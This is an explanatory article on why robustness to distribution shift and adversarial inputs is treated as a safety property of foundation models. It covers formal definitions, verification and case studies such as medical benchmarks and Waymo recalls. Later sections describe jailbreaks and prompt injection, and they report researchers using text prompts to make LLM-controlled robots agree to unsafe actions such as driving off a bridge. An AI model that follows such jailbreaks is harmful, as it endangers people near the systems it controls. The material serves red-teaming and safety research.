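# Why adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness is treated as a safety property of foundation models

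## Foundation models, distribution shift and adversarial inputs

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps a specified behaviour when its inputs or conditions change in a specified way. The change may be accidental, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or someone may design it to make the model fail. Many AI researchers, standards bodies and legislators treat robustness to both kinds of change as part of AI safety, including the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

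*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples included GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Developers usually start by training such a model on a task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting a missing word, so they can use enormous amounts of raw text or images. This stage is called pretraining. They then adapt the model to a particular job by training it further on a smaller set of examples (fine-tuning) or by giving it written instructions (a prompt). The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because the pretrained model is an unfinished base for many products, so its flaws can pass into all of them.

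Developers train a model on one part of their data, the training data, and measure its performance on another part, the test data, which they hold back from training. A benchmark is a shared test set with a scoring rule, and the score people quote from it is nearly always an average, the share of items the model got right. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and those items are a random sample of the inputs it will later receive, its success rate in use will very probably be within about two percentage points of 90%. If the later inputs come from somewhere else, this calculation cannot predict the success rate. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that in a 2019 international contest in classifying pictures of skin lesions, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its success rate averaged across the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on a familiar kind of benchmark image to 58.8%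 on a set meant to reflect the variety of clinical practice.

It is hard to decide which prompts to test a foundation model on, because users can phrase the same task in countless ways. GPT-3, for example, was far better at addition when users wrote the numbers with commas. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* cites this as one reason why it is hard to establish from any finite set of prompts that such a model cannot do a task.

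### Distribution shift

A distribution here describes which inputs and labels occur and how often. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives once deployed. Statisticians distinguish three standard kinds, all of which can occur in a single hospital.

Suppose the hospital adapts a foundation model to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays, using several years of its own images (x) and its radiologists' diagnoses (y). The joint distribution P(x, y) equals P(x), how often each kind of image occurs, times P(y | x), how likely pneumonia is given the image. It also equals P(y), how common pneumonia is, times P(x | y), what chests with and without pneumonia look like. The kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these terms changes.

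In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a hospital might replace its scanner with one that produces images with a different contrast. A radiologist would still read any given image the same way, but the model was trained on few images like these. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a common correction, which is to weight each training example by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in training. If the new scanner supplied 1% of the training images and will supply half of the future ones, each of its training images counts fifty times. The result then depends heavily on a few images, and the variance of such estimates can be very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close. If the training data contain no images from the new scanner, there is nothing to re-weight, and an image from it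 is an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input of a kind that the training or test data did not represent.

Amodei and colleagues also note that the correction assumes P(y | x) has not changed. The hospital cannot check this without diagnoses for the new images, and it will have few of those when it first switches scanners. If the assumption is wrong, the model may fail without anyone noticing.

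In label shift, which medical researchers call prevalence shift, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, pneumonia becomes more or less common but looks the same. Suppose a model detects 90% of pneumonia cases and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. During a winter epidemic in which 20% of patients have pneumonia, about 69% of its alarms are correct. In summer, when 2% have it, only about 16% are. Overall accuracy is 90% in both seasons, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would miss the change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that methods that work well against changes in image acquisition, such as a new scanner, fail against changes in prevalence, so a hospital has to identify the kind of shift as well as detect it.

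In concept shift, the relation P(y | x) changes. The hospital might start recording pneumonia only after a positive laboratory test, so that an image that once counted as a case no longer does. Old labels for such images are wrong under the new rule, and re-weighting the data cannot correct them. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) treats changes in annotation policy as concept shift and warns that correcting for it may require experts to relabel data by hand.

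Covariate and concept shift occurred together in the records of a Boston hospital. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40,000 patients treated there between 2008 and 2019. They trained separate models on each year's data to predict deaths in hospital, then tested them on every other year. The years fell into two groups, before and after the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which increased the number of diagnosis codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. The changeover coincided with worse predictions, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters to soften its effect. The dates in the records are accurate only to within a year, and the finding is an association, but the new coding system is a plausible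 cause, and it could have worsened predictions without any change in the patients.

Some changes that look important turn out to be harmless, and it can be hard to guess which ones beforehand. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) followed 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. An upgrade to a more sensitive version of a standard heart test produced no detectable shift. Changes in how often a hospital ran two other blood tests did produce one, and the model became worse at ranking patients by risk of death in several patient groups. Models trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic ones.

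The models in the Boston and Toronto studies served a single purpose. A foundation model is pretrained on one set of data and adapted on another, so "the training data" can mean either. The Stanford group gives the example of a model that is pretrained on satellite images of the whole world, adapted on labelled images of Nigeria, and then used to estimate poverty in Malawi. The model has seen landscapes like Malawi's in pretraining, but they are new relative to the adaptation data. The same could be true of images from the hospital's new scanner, if the pretraining data included images from similar machines.

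### Adversarial inputs and threat models

An adversarial input is one that someone has searched for or designed to make a model fail, unlike X-rays from a new scanner, which nobody chose for that purpose. The difference matters because a search can find failures that chance would almost never produce.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration of adversarial inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign that label. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation method. The method found adversarial inputs for every network they studied. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled a series of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes that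 people could hardly see.

Szegedy and colleagues then compared adversarial changes with random noise, using small pictures of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Two of their networks misclassified only about 1.6% of ordinary test images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, but smaller adversarial changes, averaging about 0.06, reduced both to 0% accuracy. In another comparison, the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues said the failures lie in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image will rarely hit, so a developer who tested the digit classifiers with noise alone would have judged them very reliable.

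Whether an attack is possible depends on the attacker, so security researchers write down a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For the pneumonia detector, the attacker might be a clinic that wants false positives so it can bill an insurer. The clinic can alter image files before submitting them but sees only whether the model reports pneumonia. Another attacker might have a full copy of the model and be able to compute the best change directly, as Szegedy and colleagues did. A claim that the detector is robust means little unless it specifies which of these attackers it covers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, where nobody is attacking.

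Language models have brought two kinds of attack to prominence. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. These safeguards are the trained behaviours, filters and monitors intended to stop the model from causing harm. A prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model then follows as if its user had given them. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim of a prompt injection, and Vassilev and colleagues accordingly treat direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection separately.

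### Correct answers and safe behaviour

Robustness always refers to a particular behaviour. People care about at least two behaviours in a foundation model: giving the right answer and staying within limits, for instance by refusing a dangerous request.

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, sketch a test plan for a pharmacy chatbot that handles over-the-counter medicines. Some items test whether it gives correct answers about dosage limits and drug interactions, even when the customer misspells or rephrases the question. Others test for safe behaviour, such as refusing requests for prescription drugs. A chatbot could give correct dosages despite typos but still yield to a customer who claims to be a doctor. One that refused every request would be robust in its refusals but useless to customers.

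Accuracy and safety can conflict on a single request. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a poison, an accurate explanation is worse than a garbled one. For a pneumonia detector, accuracy and safety are nearly the same, because the danger is a wrong answer.

Testing for adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness is inconsistent. Xian and colleagues looked at over 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. For a third of the models, the evidence was consistent performance across several datasets. They consider this a convenient proxy but not a guarantee, because how the datasets relate to one another is generally unknown. Tests on deliberately shifted data were available for only 5.9% of the models.

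### How robustness became a safety topic

Szegedy and colleagues presented their discovery of adversarial examples in 2013 as a puzzle about what neural networks learn. They also thought the examples could improve ordinary accuracy. When they mixed them into the training data of a small digit classifier, its error rate fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) drew a more worrying conclusion, that classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that make an answer correct.

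In 2016, Amodei and colleagues explicitly made distributional shift a safety problem. It was one of five research problems they listed concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. Their running example was a fictional office-cleaning robot, which in this case has learned on factory floors that harsh cleaning agents work well and then uses them in an office. They worried most about confident errors. A classifier might give a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no one sends the case to a human for review. They therefore wanted a model in new conditions to perform well often and to detect when it is performing badly. They supported work on security but treated it as a different class of problem, so their list did not focus on deliberate attacks.

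The 2021 Stanford report on foundation models covered distribution shift, security and AI safety in separate chapters. Bommasani and colleagues were hopeful about distribution shift. CLIP and an older image classifier both scored 76% on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, but CLIP's accuracy was 35% higher on a version made up of sketches. Still, they did not expect foundation models to solve the problem completely. They expected continued trouble with facts that change over time and with spurious correlations (cues, such as a grassy background in pictures of cows, that predict the label only in the training data). The security chapter reported that scale had so far done little to improve robustness against worst-case adversarial changes. The AI safety chapter listed "catastrophic robustness failures" in weapons systems and critical infrastructure as one of two ways in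 which advanced models might contribute to a catastrophe. It described such large-scale risks as more speculative than the problems in the other two chapters.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) went furthest in treating robustness as a safety property. It divided safety research into four areas and put robustness first, describing it as the ability to withstand hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. The other three areas were monitoring, alignment (getting models to pursue hard-to-specify human values) and systemic safety, which covers wider dangers such as cyberattacks on the systems around a model. The paper divided robustness into robustness to rare and extreme events and robustness to adversaries, so it treated distribution shift and adversarial attacks as parts of one safety problem.

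Hendrycks and colleagues use stop signs as their example of the first half. A sign may be tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt, or held upside down by a traffic officer, in which case drivers should ignore it. Each case is rare, but there are many of them, and models were still unreliable on them despite vast collections of driving data. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted benchmarks hard enough to show where a system fails. They also wanted tests for agents that competently carry out the wrong task, such as an assistant that smoothly books a flight to the wrong city.

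"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argued that work on adversaries had focused too narrowly on the tiny pixel changes studied since 2013. Malware writers, for example, only need to evade the detector, and their code doesn't have to resemble a harmless program. The paper proposed studying visible attacks, attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance, and attackers who can only query a model. It also suggested that training against a worst-case adversary might help with unusual accidents, which would let researchers work on both problems together. It placed the second demand from 2016, that a model detect when it is failing, under monitoring, which included research on detecting anomalies and on making a model's stated confidence match its actual success rate.

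The agenda won support through argument more than through a record of harm. Much of the case rests on comparisons with other technologies, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading programs briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off share values. Hendrycks and colleagues also define safety research so broadly that robustness was bound to qualify, as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks.

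Others have since classified distribution shift and adversarial problems differently. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) lists distribution shift among the safety problems that researchers study without an attacker in mind, and discusses adversarial problems under safety and security jointly. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) criticizes earlier work for linking shift to safety mostly by informal analogy, without comparing rigorous definitions of the two.

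## What "safety property" means when it is said of robustness

"Safety property" is a technical term in computer science, with an exact definition from the 1980s. Aircraft and power plant engineers mean something different by safety, and AI researchers who list robustness under safety often mean only that working on it lowers the risk of harm. Some kinds of robustness fit all three meanings, and others fit only one or two.

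### The formal definition

The term comes from Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). When a program runs several processes at once, their steps can interleave in too many ways to test them all, so Lamport wanted proofs. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer of fixed size and another takes them out. The safety property is that the first never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one.

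Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls making the idea of safety rigorous in 1984. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a slightly different version a year later. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs it allows. P is a safety property if every run that violates P goes wrong at some definite point, after which nothing can put it right:

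for every run σ outside P, there is a number i such that every run that begins with the first i states of σ is also outside P.

A single finite run can show that a program lacks a safety property, but no finite run can show that it lacks a liveness property, because the required event may still happen later. For example, a program that has not responded for an hour may still respond in the next minute.

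The definition covers any bad event that happens at an identifiable moment, however trivial. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first-come-first-served service, where the bad event is someone jumping the queue.

For a chatbot, a run is a conversation. "It never tells a customer to exceed the maximum dose" is a safety property because a single transcript can refute it. Resistance to jailbreaks also fits the formal definition if the developer claims that no input will produce the forbidden answer.

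### Local robustness and pairs of runs

Researchers who try to prove things about neural networks mostly study local robustness, which concerns the neighbourhood of one input x, such as a single X-ray. If f(x) is the label the model gives and e is a permitted distance, the model is locally robust at x when

for every x′ within distance e of x, f(x′) = f(x).

A model is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same diagnosis for every image within a set distance of x, where the distance might be the largest change to any pixel. This definition does not include the correct diagnosis, so a model that misses pneumonia in x and in every image near it is locally robust at x.

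The formula compares two runs, one on x and one on x′. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of requirements that apply to a system's whole set of runs and cannot be checked one run at a time. Its main examples come from computer security. One is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users see. Checking it requires comparing a run with those commands to a run without them. A rule that hidden text in a web page must not change what an AI assistant does has the same form.

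Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, lists robustness among the requirements that cannot be checked on individual runs. But Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, call local robustness a safety property and reserve "hyperproperty" for a global version. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why local robustness doesn't require comparing runs. The reference input x is fixed, so a verifier can compute f(x) once and treat it as a constant. A single run on a perturbed input x′ can then refute the claim. Global robustness lets x range over all inputs, so a counterexample must be a pair of inputs.

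Global robustness is too strict if it requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to get the same label. A chain of small steps connects any X-ray to any other, and the label could not change at any step, so the model would have to give every image the same label. Boetius and Leue describe two ways to avoid this. One can either allow small changes in the model's scores or add an extra output that means "not robust here". Fukuda and colleagues take the first approach, requiring that an output differ by at most δ when two inputs differ by at most ε. A car's cruise control, for instance, should not brake much harder because a sensor reading has changed slightly.

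Global robustness can still be verified formally, even though it requires comparing pairs of runs. Clarkson and Schneider showed that if k runs are always enough to refute a requirement, one can turn it into an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applies this to neural networks with two copies. This takes a lot of computation, however, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already described global robustness as significantly harder to check than local robustness.

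### Proving local robustness

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), by Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, was an early work that used the word "safety" for local robustness. They were concerned about self-driving cars, where a misread image could cause a crash. An image classifier has no formal specification, because the standard it should meet is human judgement. Researchers had traditionally expressed its correctness as a risk, the probability of a wrong label over the expected distribution of images. Huang and colleagues instead considered each decision separately and called it safe if no permitted change within a region around the image alters the label. This definition does not include the danger of a crash, although that danger motivated it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) takes this usage for granted, calling local robustness "a widely studied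 safety property".

The user of such a method chooses the region and has to make sure that a person would give everything in it the same label. This is hard for text because "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by only one character, yet a pharmacy chatbot ought to respond to them differently.

Testing cannot establish local robustness, even for small images. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 colour values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3^3,072 variants, which is too many to test. A verifier instead works through the network layer by layer and computes, for each neuron, a range guaranteed to contain every value it can take for any allowed input. If the original label scores highest for all values in the final ranges, the verifier has proved local robustness.

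These ranges are usually wider than necessary, which leads to false alarms. Suppose two neurons each output x when x is positive and zero otherwise (a common design called a ReLU), and a third subtracts one output from the other. The result is always zero. But if x can be anything from −1 to 1, a verifier that tracks only ranges will compute a range of 0 to 1 for each of the first two neurons and −1 to 1 for the difference.

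Fukuda and colleagues describe the standard remedy, branch and bound. The verifier splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is positive and one where it is negative. Within each case the neuron follows a straight line, so simple algebra gives the exact answer. Each neuron split this way can double the number of cases, so 30 neurons can produce more than a billion. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that for some networks, any verifier that always reaches an answer needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

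An annual competition tracks the progress of these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams entered. A tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. When tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply the input that caused it, and the organisers ran the network on that input. This check became stricter in 2026. Earlier contests allowed a small numerical tolerance, so one tool's proof and another's counterexample to the same claim could both count as correct.

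The competition's networks ranged from aircraft collision detection to database indexes, so the same tools and formats were used for claims whether or not they involved an obvious danger. The largest scored network had 138 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but the image classifiers based on transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, had fewer than 80,000.

Foundation models are far larger than this, and their inputs are harder to cover. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers claims about every possible text up to a given length. The number of texts grows exponentially with that length, and a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^47 texts of just ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical proofs must cover sets of inputs that are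 structured enough to handle as a group.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) reports that most defences for language models have no provable guarantees, but expects proofs of individual properties to become feasible for models with billions of parameters. Meanwhile, developers rely mainly on failed attacks as evidence of robustness, although *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* points out that failing to find a successful attack does not prove that none exists. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives an example from the classifiers that screen requests to language models. Some had performed well in tests, but mathematical analysis found regions where they fail, without anyone writing an adversarial prompt.

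### Accuracy under distribution shift

"The model is right on at least 90% of images from the new scanner" is a different sort of claim. If the model gets the first 100 images wrong, the claim becomes wildly improbable, but it isn't contradicted, because getting the next 900 right would bring the success rate to 90%. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about the requirement that a computer service's average response time, over all its runs, stay below one second. However slow the responses so far, enough quick ones would bring the average down. The requirement is not a safety property, even in their extended sense, because no finite set of runs can refute it.

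If the claim is that the model gets at least 90% of a fixed set of 1,000 test images right, 101 errors refute it, though no single error does. But the hospital cares about future patients, whose images it can't list in advance.

Robustness to accidental changes can still be a safety property in the formal sense. Huang and colleagues designed their method for scratches and changes of camera angle or lighting as well as for attacks. The claim "for every change of contrast up to 20%, the diagnosis stays the same" is about an accidental change, and one altered image can refute it. Many claims about attacks are statistical, such as "this attack works on 5% of attempts", and so don't fit the formal definition. To fit it, a claim has to cover every input in a stated set, whether or not an attacker is involved.

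The word "certified" can hide the difference between limiting failures and ruling them out. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) describes certificates that guarantee a language model's performance on altered versions of a prompt up to a stated failure ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, up to one altered prompt in ten may still fail. This may be good enough for many uses, but not for a developer who needs the model never to fail.

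### Safety, reliability and security

Safety engineers start by identifying the losses they want to prevent. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) includes death, injury, destroyed property, environmental harm and mission failure among these. The engineers then look for hazards that could lead to such losses, judge how severe the results would be, and try to remove or control the hazards.

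Reliability means doing a specified job dependably. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", because safety is a property of the whole system rather than of any single component. Suppose a hospital's detector flags pneumonia perfectly, and its scheduling software is designed to send unflagged patients home. A patient with a collapsed lung but no pneumonia then goes home untreated, although both programs worked as intended. A railway barrier that drops whenever its power fails can be safe without being reliable, because even if it breaks down every week, its breakdowns don't put cars in front of trains.

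A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Relationship of reliability and safety*, observed that a single counterexample refutes the view that reliability guarantees safety in all possible systems. That is enough to establish a statement as general as Leveson's, but in a particular system, the reliability of one component may still be what keeps people alive.

Robustness means keeping a specified behaviour when conditions change, so it is closer to reliability than to safety. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how engineers connect robustness to safety. Engineers start with the hazards of the whole system, such as a self-driving car. They work out how each component, such as the pedestrian detector, could contribute to those hazards, and use this to derive the component's safety requirements.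 They present the evidence that the system meets its requirements in a structured argument called a safety case.

All of this holds only for the conditions the designers planned for. A car built for Europe, for example, is not designed for Chinese traffic signs. Its safety case doesn't cover them, so the car also needs a way to detect when it is outside the planned conditions. On this approach, a robustness requirement is a safety requirement if an engineer can trace it to a hazard.

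A safety engineer treats a new scanner and a tampered X-ray as possible causes of the same hazard, a patient going untreated. Security assumes an adversary, so a security engineer concentrates on the tampering, and also on attacks that may endanger nobody. For example, a clinic that tampers with X-rays to cheat its insurer hurts a patient only if a doctor acts on the false diagnosis.

### Robustness as a research agenda

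When Hendrycks and colleagues put robustness first among their areas of safety research, they used "safety" more loosely than either the verifiers or the engineers. In this research-agenda sense, robustness counts as safety work because improving it lowers the risk of harm, so an improvement in average-case performance can qualify. If a detector's accuracy on images from the new scanner rises from 80% to 90%, it makes half as many errors. If those errors were harming patients, fewer patients will be harmed, even though nobody has proved that any particular error never happens.

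Whether a piece of work meets this standard depends on its actual consequences, and the answer can differ between systems. Not all researchers treat robustness as part of safety. A study from Princeton University, for example, scores the two separately.

### Four test cases

A model that refuses every request satisfies the strictest form of global robustness, because its output never changes. It also never gives dangerous instructions. But it lacks a liveness property, that legitimate questions eventually get an answer. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, and a developer who specified only the safety half would have to approve this model. An engineer would consider where the model is used. Its refusals are a nuisance on a shopping site but a hazard in a pharmacy, where a customer who has taken too many painkillers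 and asks what to do gets no help. The model would also do little for a research agenda aimed at reducing risk, since most people would switch to one that answers.

A model can be robust in its obedience to harmful requests. For example, it might write malware whether the request is in English or Welsh, with or without typos. A verifier could in principle prove that it obeys consistently, so the model can pass the formal test for that behaviour while failing the test "never writes malware". In engineering terms, it is a reliable component of a dangerous system. Making its obedience more robust would increase the risk, because a brittle version would sometimes fail to produce the malware.

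The third case is a spelling tool that fails when someone types in capital letters. It violates local robustness, so it lacks a safety property in the formal sense. But the writer sees a silly suggestion and ignores it. There is no hazard for an engineer to control, and repairing the tool would not reduce the risk of serious harm. The same failure would be dangerous if a hospital built the tool into its prescription software and let it correct words automatically, because it might change hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, into hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure.

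In the last case, a fragile component has a reliable fallback. Suppose the pneumonia detector does badly on images from the new scanner, but a radiologist reads every image before any patient goes home. The detector is not robust, but the hospital as a whole may be safe, depending on how often the detector and the radiologist miss the same cases. If each misses 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, only 1% of cases get past both. That share can rise to 10% if they struggle with the same faint images, and at 10% the radiologist adds no protection.

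A fallback that uses machine learning, such as a monitor for unfamiliar images, can fail too and needs its own evidence that it works. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) recommends that, where possible, designers eliminate a hazard or make it much less likely without relying on backups. For example, the hospital might keep the old scanner until it has tested the detector on images from the new one. If the fallback works, making the detector more robust may save the radiologist time without making patients safer.

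Together, the cases suggest that a behaviour's robustness matters to safety when losing that behaviour creates a hazard that nothing else catches. None of the three senses states this condition by itself.

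## From unexpected inputs to harm in safety-critical applications

Whether a model's failure on an unusual input creates a hazard that nothing else catches depends on what people use the model for and what surrounds it, so the case for calling robustness a safety property cannot rest on the model's behaviour alone. The whole argument has five premises:

1. Deployed models meet inputs that their tests did not represent.
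2. Average scores do not reveal how models fail on those inputs.
3. Adversaries can find such inputs on purpose.
4. In some uses, a failure causes serious harm that nothing catches in time.
5. Many applications share one base model, so their failures coincide.

If these claims are all true, a good average score does not show that a foundation model is safe to use in safety-critical applications. Its developers and users also need evidence of how it behaves on unfamiliar and adversarial inputs.

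The argument still holds without some of its premises. If premises 1, 2 and 4 are true, a hospital that relies on a model has reason to worry about the model's robustness, even if nobody attacks it and no other hospital uses it. Attackers would make failures more likely, and a shared model could cause failures in many places at once. Without premise 4, however, the argument shows only that some products are worse than their scores suggest.

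Premise 4 might hold in medicine, driving, robotics and software agents. The evidence ranges from cases where harm occurred to studies showing only that it could, and it isn't always clear how much a foundation model contributed.

### Medical questions with altered answers

Language models' high scores on medical exams have encouraged calls to use them in clinics. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models still score well when a familiar answer is missing. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

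All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, went from 63 correct answers to 57. OpenAI's o3-mini, which has similar training, went from 65 to 54. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, fell from 55 to 29, and the other three each gave 18 to 25 fewer correct answers.

Because the medical content is the same in both versions, Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on matching patterns. But the altered questions are also harder because a model can no longer pick the most plausible option without being sure of it. It has to be confident that every specific diagnosis or treatment on the list is wrong. Doctors might also do worse on the altered questions, but the study did not test any doctors.

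The experiment tested foundation models but involved no patients, so it is evidence of a weakness that could cause harm, not of harm itself. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better on unaltered exams. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5 and three competitors scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Those scores do not show whether an altered answer would still mislead the newer models, because the older ones also scored high on the original questions.

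Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes another test, in which researchers took 21 language models through a series of clinical scenarios. When given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. All of them did poorly at earlier steps, such as listing possible diagnoses to test. Real patients arrive without complete information, so a clinic that let a model work alone would depend on those earlier steps.

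### Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, issued two recalls in 2026 because its cars had driven into closed freeway lanes. The first recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo described the defect to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April, and five more times on 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

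The problem returned in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November and that three more cars entered coned-off lanes three days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles.

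Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events behind the November recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Regulators acted on the hazard before it had led to a loss. A second recall on the same day followed a collision at an intersection, where something temporarily blocked a Waymo car's view of the police officer whose hand signals it was obeying. Claims Journal also mentions two federal investigations into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January. It would be premature to blame that accident on an unfamiliar input while the investigations are open.

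Waymo developed this driving software partly with a foundation model. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to drive, simulate traffic and evaluate driving. The adapted models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them. One component of the large model builds on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and is meant to help with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane.

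It is less clear that the foundation model caused the closed-lane entries. The July filing attributes them to the driving system as a whole. According to the filing, the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a failure to interpret an unusual scene, but a car could make the second error even if it interpreted the scene correctly. The recalls therefore show that failures under uncommon conditions can create a serious hazard and persist after repeated repairs, but they are weaker evidence that unfamiliarity caused those failures.

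Self-driving cars have had similar trouble with school buses. The regulator is investigating whether a late-2025 software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

### Robots that take instructions in words

Some robots now use a language model to turn ordinary requests into movements. This makes them easier to instruct, but a jailbreak can then produce a physical action. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that people can trick such robots into unsafe actions, and that they therefore need several layers of safeguards that take account of the robots' surroundings.

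In a 2024 experiment described in ASSET Center's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, researchers attacked three robotic systems controlled by language models and subverted all three. Among other things, they could get the systems to agree to drive off a bridge. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, by one of the researchers behind the *Science Robotics* paper, reports that the team used only basic text prompts and did not hack any hardware.

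These experiments directly involved foundation models and showed that harm was possible, though they caused none. Three systems are too few to estimate how often an attack would succeed on robots in general. The researchers also had access to the robots and could give them instructions. An attacker might find it harder to get that access to a robot in a locked warehouse than to write the prompt.

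The experiments do show why safeguards designed for a chatbot may be inadequate for a robot. A chatbot can often recognise a dangerous request from its wording, such as a question about how to make a poison. But the command "Move forward two metres" is harmless in an empty corridor and dangerous at the top of a staircase. To refuse it at the right time, a robot has to connect the words with what its sensors detect. The inputs it must handle safely therefore include the surroundings in every place where someone might use it. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), a university statement on the paper, describes efforts to align AI with human values as "falling dangerously short in robotic systems".

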